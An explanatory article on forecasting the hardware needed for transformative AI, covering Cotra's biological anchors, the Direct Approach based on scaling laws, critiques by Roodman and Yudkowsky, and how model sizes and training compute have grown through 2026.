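# Is the Hardware for Transformative AI Within Reach? Estimates of Compute, Model Size and Hardware Growth

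## What does it mean to say the hardware is large but achievable?

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer tunes these parameters by working through examples and correcting errors. This tuning is called training, and the overall method is called deep learning. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, or compute, and much of the progress since 2012 has come from using more of it.

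Forecasters have asked how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), a system that changes the economy as thoroughly as the industrial revolution did, and when somebody could afford it. A common answer is that it would take far more compute than past systems used, but that growing hardware could supply it within decades. The best-known version is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI. Cotra estimated the compute from biological quantities such as the speed of the human brain, then projected when an AI developer could buy that much. The research group Epoch AI treats how much compute is needed and when it will be affordable as separate questions, and considers the second much easier. Forecasters can extrapolate trends in chip prices and spending, but they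 have no such trend for a machine nobody has built.

### Three claims in one premise

"Large but achievable" bundles together three claims:

1. Deep learning, at some finite scale, is enough to produce transformative AI.
2. That scale is far above anything developers have used so far.
3. Growth in hardware, including growth in the money people spend on it, can reach that scale within decades.

Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true, except that if deep learning never suffices, "that scale" refers to nothing. Forecasters avoid this problem by choosing a number in advance, usually by comparison with the brain, and asking about that number instead.

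Cotra uses the human brain as a proof of concept that some finite scale is enough, because brains are finite physical objects that do everything human work requires. But the existence of a capable network does not show that today's training methods would find one. To argue that they would, a forecaster needs something closer to the "strong scaling hypothesis" of the writer Gwern Branwen. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on computing hardware, describes this as the claim that once researchers have an architecture that scales, training ever larger versions of it will yield ever more sophisticated behaviour.

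In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's work for general readers, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky addresses the common objection that trial-and-error training cannot produce human reasoning, however large the model. He doubts this, because he thinks its proponents have not defined "true reasoning" well enough to predict where AI will get stuck. He adds that a missing breakthrough would defeat the forecast only if researchers failed to find it over several decades. He also raises a more practical difficulty. The model needs a huge number of tries at the key task, and arranging them may be prohibitively hard when the task is scientific research. In that case, data centres could reach the projected size on schedule without producing transformative AI.

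The claim that the hardware must be large would be wrong if a much smaller machine turned out to be enough. Karnofsky writes that this could happen if programmers write part of the system by hand, researchers find far more efficient ways to train, or companies combine many specialised systems instead of doing one enormous training run. Transformative AI would then arrive earlier than forecast. The claim also depends on the date. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, according to a 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Every larger run since has narrowed the gap between actual training runs and the forecast requirement, so the claim was plainly true in 2020 but may not stay true.

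Suppose instead that the projected scale is huge but that training at that scale would work. Chips could still stop improving, or training could cost more than any company or state will pay. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, continues. If it does, hardware eventually meets any requirement, however large. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits Earth first, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but the forecast takes continued growth as an input, and that assumption needs its own evidence. The date also depends heavily on the rate of growth. If hardware falls short by a factor of 100 million, the gap closes in about 27 years if the compute of the largest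 training runs doubles every year, and in about 53 if it doubles every two.

### What counts as transformative

How much hardware AI needs depends on what people want it to do. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways:

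- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- They could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- An AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition itself.

He meant the term to be looser than "artificial general intelligence" (a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can), because AI could have this effect while lacking many human abilities.

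In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra described growth becoming ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from just under 3% to about 32%. Karnofsky later focused on AI systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, which he called PASTA. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, noted that some writers use "transformative AI" for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, which are much smaller than what Open Philanthropy meant.

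Full automation of labour is a stricter standard than any of these. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed the definitions, attributes the benchmark of "near-complete automation" to Ben Garfinkel. It also notes that surveys often ask when AI will match humans at between 80 and 100% of tasks. A system could pass Karnofsky's wage test and still be useless for nearly half of paid work. Full automation requires a system to do all paid work, so the hardest paid task determines how capable it must be.

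The difference affects training compute largely through the time it takes to learn whether an attempt went well. Cotra calls this time the effective horizon length, and in her formula training compute is proportional to it. Her example of a short horizon is a customer service call, where it is usually clear within seconds or minutes whether an answer was good. All else equal, a task whose results show only after a year would take about 500,000 times as much compute to learn as one whose results show after a minute. She thought that models trained on short tasks, with techniques close to those of 2020, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work. But a transformative effect might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years, and therefore much longer horizons.

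A lower bar also reduces the hardware needed to run the finished system. In later work on how suddenly AI might transform the economy, Open Philanthropy compared AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks with AI that could automate all of them. Each milestone requires AI that is good enough at the tasks and enough running copies to replace every human doing them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used an even narrower milestone, an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up.

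In practice, the definition has affected Cotra's estimate less than this logic would allow. She began with a "virtual human", a model able to do a remote worker's job about as well and as cheaply as the worker. She considered that sufficient for transformation but somewhat more than necessary, and suggested lowering the estimate by perhaps one order of magnitude to account for the difference. In its summary of her method, Epoch AI suspects that she would have used the same biological comparisons under a somewhat different definition. But in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) brought her dates forward, partly because she had lowered the bar for "transformative".

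### The units, and two ways to count training compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. *Transformative AI and Compute* likens a number of operations to a distance. The time needed to cover it depends on the vehicle's speed, which corresponds to FLOP/s, or operations per second. People often confuse the two units, but the speed of a chip or a brain is measured in FLOP/s, while the total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP.

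Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. By convention it counts only the final training run, not earlier failed attempts and experiments, so developing a model can take much more compute than this figure. Inference is running the trained model, and inference compute accumulates for as long as anyone uses the model.

There are two ways to arrive at a figure for training compute. One starts from the hardware:

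training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because processors spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 such chips deliver a total of about 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Over a 90-day training run, which is about 7.8 million seconds, they perform roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

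The other starts from the model. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* notes that training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. For a standard design the constant is about six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Correcting the parameters takes about twice as many, or four, because the computer has to calculate how the error depends on every parameter and on the output of every layer. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3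 × 10^23 FLOP. The imaginary cluster of 10,000 chips would do that in 22 hours.

The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. For models that use only a small part of their parameters per token, the formula takes the number of active parameters instead.

The premise is a comparison between the compute developers can supply, given by the hardware formula, and the compute a system needs, given by the model formula. Nobody knows how many parameters or tokens a transformative model would need, so forecasters have based their estimates on the brain instead.

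### From the speed of a brain to the cost of training

People were estimating the brain's computing power long before deep learning took off. In a 1998 essay, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing a machine-vision program needs to do the job of the retina, and scaled that up to the whole brain to get about 10^14 operations per second. The same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a range from Moravec's figure up to about 10^17 and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. Ray Kurzweil settled on about 10^16 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and projected how the price of a computer that fast would fall.

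Cotra described this tradition to Filan, naming Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Its rule of thumb was that human-level AI would arrive once a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, at perhaps $1,000 or $10,000, and the resulting forecasts tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Kurzweil expected neuroscience to supply the software, but the writers in this tradition did not estimate what it would take to find it. This weakness was showing by 2016, when Karnofsky read a review of such estimates as implying that affordable computers might already match the brain's processing power. He thought one could learn very little from the comparison about what AI could do.

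Cotra's 2020 report moved the question to training. The question became how much compute it would take to find a program that behaves like a brain, given a computer fast enough to run one. Someone with enough compute to run a model may have far too little to train it. GPT-3, for example, takes about two FLOP per parameter to process one token, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP in all, and training it took nearly a trillion times that.

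Before the report, Cotra told Filan, people tended to fall into two camps. One noted that brain-sized computers were already cheap and expected AI any day now, while the other thought deep learning could not produce it and put it some 70 years off. The shift also makes dates in between plausible, because training would take far more compute than running one brain, but an amount still within range of a growing industry.

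### What the premise leaves open

Saying the hardware is achievable does not tell us when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky's blog post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method, and the method's record so far supports him. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's assumptions about compute have mostly held up, but that her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late, chiefly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Even if the date for the training run were correct, the economy would change later, because companies and individuals have to put the system to use first.

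Affordable compute also doesn't guarantee a working system. Cotra forecast when the compute would be affordable and used that as a proxy for when transformative AI would arrive. She warned that the right data and training environments might not be ready by then, and she gave a 10% chance that the compute estimates from her biological comparisons were all far too low.

Whether anyone should build such a system is a separate question. Open Philanthropy wanted the forecast because it hoped to reduce the risks. A plausible case for arrival within 10 to 20 years would justify spending more on that work. Epoch AI expects AI that can replace human workers to speed up economic growth drastically, but qualifies its forecast by noting that people could coordinate to slow it down.

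## How much computation would it take to train such a system?

Estimates based on the brain need a figure for how fast it computes, and Cotra took hers from Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating this figure. One method adds up the computation done by the brain's parts. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and each carries between 0.1 and 2 signals per second. Carlsmith judged that imitating those signals, and the learning that accompanies them, would take between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do tasks as well as a brain does.

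A single H100 chip has about that peak speed, which leaves training as the expensive part.

### Six anchors from biology

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that a forecaster uses as a starting point. Cotra used six, and for each she estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms.

She put most of her weight on three that she called neural network anchors. They assume a model that runs at about 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, because she expected the designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain. (A second of experience is as much material as a person takes in during a second, which for reading is three or four words.) They also assume that the model has as many parameters as an ordinary neural network of that speed would have, roughly 3 × 10^14. The training requirement follows from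 a simple product:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Bigger models need more examples, though not quite in proportion. In her central case, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

The "seconds per example" are the effective horizon length, or how long it takes to get feedback during training. This was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible, so she split the possibilities into three ranges. The median requirement is 10^31 FLOP for horizons of around half a minute, 3 × 10^34 FLOP for horizons of around nine hours, and 10^38 FLOP for horizons of around a year.

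The case for long horizons rests on how inefficiently neural networks learn. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet the model was still less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that researchers could design such a good learning method by hand, so training would have to produce one, as natural selection did. But it can take an animal's whole youth to show whether it learns better than its rivals, and generations lasted months or years during the relevant period of evolution.

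Developers have several ways to avoid training over long horizons. A human supervisor can reward a sensible-looking step without waiting to see how it turns out, much as parents praise children for doing their homework. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together. Sometimes short-term skill is enough. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes but beat strong human players in matches of about 20 minutes, because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

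Most real work mixes short and long horizons, and Cotra offered a simple model for averaging them. In this model, a fixed share of the training examples have a horizon of one second, the same share of the remainder have a horizon of ten seconds, the same share of those still left have a horizon of 100 seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. If the share is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years. The assumption about how well short-horizon skills carry over to long-horizon tasks can therefore change the compute estimate by a factor of about 150,000, and in 2020 nobody had much evidence for either value.

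Her other three anchors use different biological quantities.

**The lifetime anchor** starts from the computation one brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, the total is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra set the median a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, because AI systems already needed far more data than a child does, babies are born with abilities that evolution supplied, and a rough comparison suggested that human technology costs three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than its natural counterparts. But she gave this anchor little credence, because if 10^27 FLOP were enough, a rich company could already have paid for the training and made a fortune.

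She used the same argument to trim the low end of every anchor. She ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the size of the training run for DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, and lowered the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28.

**The genome anchor** is based on the fact that natural selection searched through genomes rather than directly through brains. A human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so perhaps a model has to learn only that much over long horizons. If the model has as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and the horizons last one to 32 years, the median estimate for training is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

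Cotra tested the genome anchor by considering a model, smaller than a mouse's brain, that could master an unfamiliar video game in an hour. If network size determines the cost, training it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million in 2020, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. If genome size determines the cost, training would cost only $2 million to $3 million, because a mouse's genome is about as large as ours. Researchers had tried to train models that learn this way and had made little progress, which she took as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

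**The evolution anchor** adds up the computation done by every animal brain since the first neurons evolved, about 10^16 seconds ago. She estimates that the typical ancestor was no more sophisticated than a nematode worm, and that all the animals alive at any moment together performed about 10^25 FLOP per second. The total is 10^41 FLOP. She spent less time on this anchor than on any of the others.

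Cotra then gave each anchor a probability. The medium-horizon network got the most, at 30%, and the lifetime anchor the least, at 5%. She gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is too low. She thought someone could defend 25% for that, but not 50%. Animal brains, she pointed out, performed more computation in one second of evolution than AlphaStar did in its entire training, yet AlphaStar plays StarCraft and the first animals with neurons were something like tiny jellyfish. Evolution was also wasteful, because food and space determined how many animals lived, and there were far more of them than an efficient search would need. Her forecast assumes that if all the anchors are too low, no transformative AI will arrive this century.

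### Estimating from language models instead

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) base their estimate on scaling laws rather than on comparisons with the brain. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict how a model's errors shrink as the model and its training data grow. Barnett and Besiroglu call their method the Direct Approach.

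If a trained judge reads a whole scientific paper and can't tell whether a scientist or a model wrote it, the model can presumably do whatever thinking goes into a scientific paper. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* uses the term k-performance for this, where k is the length of text over which the model can pass. The question is then how much compute it takes to reach a given k.

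A scaling law can answer it. The one that Epoch AI used in its 2023 forecasting model, from work by Hoffmann and colleagues, is

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A and B are constants. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Any error above E helps a judge tell the model's text from a person's. The larger this excess error, the fewer tokens the judge needs, so a model needs a smaller excess error to pass as human in a longer text.

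Epoch AI polled its staff for the two remaining inputs. They estimated that the text would have to be between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens long, a range chosen with scientific papers in mind, and that human judges would need about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal statistician to reach the same verdict. With the middle of both ranges and a judge who must be 90% sure, the formula gives roughly 10^34 FLOP.

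This method is hardly more precise than counting nematodes, though it looks more rigorous. Small changes in the inputs have enormous effects because the exponents in the scaling law are so low. Requiring the model to pass the test on a text ten times as long multiplies the compute by about three million. The staff's range for the length of the text alone can therefore move the answer by 13 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI called its inputs "illustrative and highly speculative" and noted that the law comes from models trained on internet text rather than scientific writing.

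The Direct Approach also gives an upper bound, since a model doesn't have to pass for a human to be useful. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* points out that a model can be better than any person at a task and still be very easy to tell apart from one. There may also be ways to automate good reasoning with less compute. To allow for this, Epoch AI moved its estimates down towards 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run in 2023, by cutting the gap in orders of magnitude by two sevenths. This lowers an estimate of 10^34 FLOP to about 3 × 10^31. The size of the cut is a judgement, and the scaling law doesn't support one fraction over another.

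Barnett's own estimate in 2023 was close to the reduced figure. It centred on 10^32 FLOP using that year's algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. This is closer to Cotra's numbers than it looks, because her estimates assume older algorithms, which need more compute for the same result. Barnett guessed that algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. At that rate, 10^32 FLOP in 2023 would have been about 10^33 in 2020, within a factor of 40 of her medium-horizon anchor.

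Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which Astral Codex Ten describes as an updated version of Cotra's, adds the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. Davidson raised the compute requirement by one order of magnitude because he was forecasting full automation, a stricter standard. In a version with deliberately aggressive assumptions, the median requirement is 10^31 FLOP.

| Estimate | Starting point | Central figure | Range or main uncertainty | Algorithms of |
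|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the brain | Signals between neurons, among other methods | 10^15 FLOP/s (a speed) | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | Not applicable |
| Lifetime anchor (5% weight) | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | Standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude | 2020 |
| Short-horizon network (20%) | Brain's speed, ordinary network | 10^31 FLOP | Horizons of 1 second to 17 minutes | 2020 |
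| Genome anchor (10%) | Brain's speed, bytes in the genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | Horizons of 1 to 32 years | 2020 |
| Medium-horizon network (30%) | Brain's speed, ordinary network | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | Horizons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 2020 |
| Long-horizon network (15%) | Brain's speed, ordinary network | 10^38 FLOP | Horizons of 12 days to 32 years | 2020 |
| Evolution anchor (10%) | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | Standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude | 2020 |
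| Direct Approach | Scaling law and a human judge | About 10^34 FLOP, as an upper bound | More than 13 orders of magnitude | 2023 |
| Barnett's own view | His judgement, allowing for the upper bound | 10^32 FLOP | 3 orders of magnitude either way | 2023 |
| Davidson's model, aggressive version | Cotra's framework, full automation | 10^31 FLOP | One version of several | 2022 |

The faster compute grows, the less it matters which anchor is right. The lowest and highest training estimates are 13 orders of magnitude apart. Getting from one to the other would take 43 years if compute doubled every year, and 13 years if it grew tenfold every year, which is about the rate Astral Codex Ten reports when better algorithms are included.

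### Averaging hypotheses that contradict each other

Cotra took a weighted average of her anchors to get a single forecast. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected that the anchors contradict each other. He argued that they are all meant to measure the same quantity, the compute that a transformative model needs. The standard Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their probability distributions. Averaging the distributions ignores the fact that a single true value has to fit all the measurements.

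The two procedures give very different results. Suppose the only anchors were the lifetime anchor at 10^28 FLOP and the evolution anchor at 10^41, both with the same bell-shaped uncertainty. Averaging the two distributions puts most of the probability near one anchor or the other. Multiplying them produces a single peak between 10^34 and 10^35, where neither distribution has much probability. Roodman acknowledged that this looks odd, but said that the peak is the least unlikely value given everything we know.

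Critics of his review replied that each anchor is a hypothesis about what the first transformative model will be like, not a measurement, and that at most one of them can be true. Training such a model either takes feedback over years or it doesn't, and somebody who is unsure should give each possibility a probability, as Cotra did. Averaging the two estimates instead could produce a figure that is wrong in both cases.

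The critics seem right about the mathematics. But Roodman was less interested in the formula than in finding one explanation for why the anchors differ so much, and here he had a point. He proposed modelling two levels of training at once. A single network learns, as an animal does over its life, and researchers search for better designs, as evolution did. On this view, the lifetime and evolution anchors describe two parts of one process, and the useful question is how much of evolution's work human designers have already done, which Cotra's weights don't measure.

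The averaging made little difference to Cotra's central estimate. Astral Codex Ten notes that the high and low anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon network would barely change the forecast. The averaging matters more at the extremes. For example, most of the chance of needing less than 10^30 FLOP comes from a few low-end assumptions that Cotra thought unlikely.

### Does the brain tell us anything about AI?

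Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, dismissed the whole approach of basing these estimates on biology. He observed that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody thinks AI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they will also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing the two seems reasonable only because we understand so little about how either would produce intelligence.

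Yudkowsky gave some reasons to think the differences are large. Neurons typically fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel, whereas a chip can perform a billion sequential steps in a second. Parallel work can always be done in sequence, but the reverse isn't always true, so some tasks that take a brain a great deal of computation should take a chip very little. Neurons are also noisy, and evolution had little time to refine the abilities that set humans apart. He was confident that a good enough designer could build a mind equal to a human's with less computation than the brain uses. But nobody knows how much designers will understand by a given year, or how much hardware they will need at that level of understanding.

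This leads to his more damaging claim, that estimates based on today's best method tend to be too high. Around 2006 somebody suggested to him that AI would need as much computation as evolution, which they put at about 10^43 operations. He thought the figure was absurdly high even then, because it described the most computation-heavy method anybody could think of. By 2020 researchers had a method that needed less computation, and Cotra based most of her estimate on it. He expected them to have found one that needed even less by 2040. Widening an estimate's range on both sides doesn't correct for this bias.

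Cotra did allow for better algorithms, by assuming that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that, at that rate, someone in 2006 could have built a professional-level Go player with the methods of the day and only eight to sixteen times as much compute as DeepMind's AlphaGo used a decade later. He didn't believe this, because researchers in 2006 were only just discovering how to train networks with more than a few layers.

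In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky agreed that AI will probably not come from one gigantic training run of the kind Cotra described, and showed that her report had said so. She had argued that once developers can afford such a run, somebody may well have succeeded that way or with a cheaper method. The cost of the brute-force method is therefore a soft upper bound on the cost of AI, even if cheaper methods exist. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that the anchors make some views hard to defend. On Cotra's projections, by 2060 developers could afford almost any training run one can imagine needing, and researchers would have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles. He gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by then, and could sympathise with 25% or 75%, but not with anything outside that range.

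Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that any AI forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away, and noted that a 2020 forecast of 2050 fits it exactly. Karnofsky replied that the data fit the rule only loosely, that his own median was 40 years, and that "a few decades" had been a good forecast for the last few decades. Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match humans around 2010, or by 2020 if he was off by a factor of a thousand. If AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky's own writing seemed to imply, Moravec did impressively well for someone predicting a technology that nobody knew how to build.

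The point about 20 watts doesn't undermine the bounding argument. Cotra's neural network anchors describe a method a developer could try, training a network of a certain size on a certain number of examples, whereas knowing the brain's power supply doesn't tell you how to build anything. The brain is used only as a guide to how big the network should be. If that training would work, the bound holds no matter how differently brains and chips compute.

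Most readers wanted more than a bound, and Cotra didn't use hers purely as one. She treated her probabilities as a rough central estimate, reasoning that missing data and a general burden of proof on dramatic predictions would offset the less compute-intensive routes she had left out. That offset was a matter of judgement, so Yudkowsky's complaint has some merit here. Karnofsky conceded a related point, that someone who expects AI soon for other reasons will find no reason in the anchors to change their mind.

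### Would any affordable scale be enough?

The bound fails if the brute-force method doesn't work, and Yudkowsky suspected it wouldn't. He guessed in 2021 that if GPT-3's design were scaled up to the size of a human brain and trained in the usual way, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something not too far from that design was a strong contender. This was probably the real disagreement between them, although neither wrote much about it.

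Others have had similar doubts. In 2020, Neil Thompson and colleagues argued that progress in deep learning depended so heavily on extra computing power that continuing in the same way would soon become unaffordable. On their argument, a large enough model might work, but nobody could pay for it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues instead that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become.

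The scaling law behind the Direct Approach makes the compute requirement a serious worry, because each halving of the part of a model's error that training can remove takes about 90 times as much compute. Going from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP to Barnett's 10^32 would allow a little over four halvings, which would cut the removable error to about a twentieth. Optimists and pessimists can accept this law and still disagree about whether a twentieth is small enough for transformative AI.

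Astral Codex Ten finds that, as of 2026, the scaling laws have mostly continued and nothing has replaced the basic approach Cotra had in mind. That counts against Yudkowsky's guess that models would level off just past GPT-3. The largest surprise came in 2024, when developers found that models do much better if they compute for longer before answering. Astral Codex Ten doesn't consider this a big enough change to vindicate Yudkowsky, though it credits him with expecting AI sooner than Cotra did.

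It also reports measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time it takes a person. By 2026 the best systems had progressed to tasks that take hours and were approaching those that take a day. Astral Codex Ten takes this to rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take seconds and hasn't transformed the economy. This seems to confuse the length of the tasks a finished system can do, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is how long it takes during training to find out whether an attempt was any good. If a system can work for hours after learning mainly from quick feedback, its skills are carrying over from short tasks to long ones, which is one way Cotra thought the short-horizon anchor might turn out to be right.

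None of this proves that more scale will be enough. A scaling law predicts how well a model guesses the next token, but it takes a further argument to show that a model that guesses well enough can run a laboratory. Cotra's estimate could be useful even if LeCun is right, because he objects to language models, whereas her anchors would cover any large neural network, including one that learns by competing against copies of itself in a simulated world. His view is a bigger problem for the Direct Approach, which assumes that a language model will be enough.

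The models of 2020 lacked some abilities, chiefly that of learning new skills quickly, and Cotra thought they might simply be too small. By her estimate, they should have been less capable than a mouse and only somewhat more capable than a bee, and she saw nothing that clearly contradicted this. She gave about an 80% chance that the long-horizon network, or something that needed less computation, would work. She could understand an estimate of one in three, but not one much lower.

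## How large would the model be, and could enough copies be run?

Cotra derived her figure of about 3 × 10^14 (300 trillion) parameters from the model's assumed speed of 10^16 FLOP/s, not from the number of synapses in the brain, which is slightly higher.

In most designs, processing one input takes between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter. Cotra assumed that a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. People read about four words a second, and even fighter pilots take about a tenth of a second to react, so the model would have little need to go faster. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra chose about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, a little above the middle of the range, because researchers would try to keep the parameter count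 down, since smaller models need less training data.

The ratio is only a rule of thumb, and designers can depart from it in either direction. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did enormous amounts of calculation with few learned parameters. GShard, a Google model from 2020, used only a small fraction of its parameters for each input.

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was about 1,700 times smaller than Cotra's figure. Six years later, the largest well-known open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download, are still about 300 times smaller than that figure. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has roughly as many, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes it as the most capable open model at the time. Like GShard, both models use only some of their parameters for each token. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion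 and Kimi uses 32 billion, so both have fewer active parameters than GPT-3.

The leading closed developers don't publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders guess from prices. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin while Moonshot sells Kimi at close to cost, and infers that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi. But even a model ten times Kimi's size would be only one-thirtieth of Cotra's figure.

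### Why size grew more slowly than training compute

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. If xAI had trained on only 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, and used all the extra compute to train a larger model, that model would have had about 280 trillion parameters, almost exactly Cotra's figure.

Developers had a good reason not to do this. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, whose scaling law the Direct Approach uses, found that the large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about as much training compute. They concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, at about 20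 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so by this rule OpenAI would have done better to spend the same compute on a model of about 50 billion parameters.

Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so at a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the best model size grows only with the square root of compute. With a hundred times the compute, the best model is ten times as large. The same ratio can be used for a rough check on Cotra's estimates. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need 6 × 10^15 tokens, and training it would take about 10^31 FLOP. That matches the median for her short-horizon anchor, which she reached with a different formula for data.

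GShard, Kimi and Mistral Large 4 are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. This lets developers add parameters without adding much computation, but it also makes the total number of parameters a poor guide to how much computation a model does. Kimi performs about two FLOP per second for each parameter when it generates 35 tokens a second, whereas Cotra assumed 30 FLOP per second for each parameter. A model with Kimi's ratio that performed as many FLOP per second as Cotra assumed would have over 4 × 10^15 parameters, which is more than the number of synapses in the brain.

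Developers have also found other uses for their compute, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, and letting the model reason at length before it answers. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's initial training on text after GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed many people. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that continuing the earlier trend would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it needed them for experiments and customers. Training models to reason gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost.

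Reasoning and reinforcement learning also add to the compute that larger models need. Both require the model to generate many tokens, and the arithmetic for each token grows with the number of active parameters. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that bigger models take more compute to run as well as to train, and that for years people paid too little attention to the compute needed to run them.

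The slowdown in model size growth may be temporary. *Transformer* reports that the cost of this later training was catching up with the cost of initial training, which would make larger models attractive again. Josh You expected the next big step in initial training, to 10^27 FLOP, in 2027 at the earliest.

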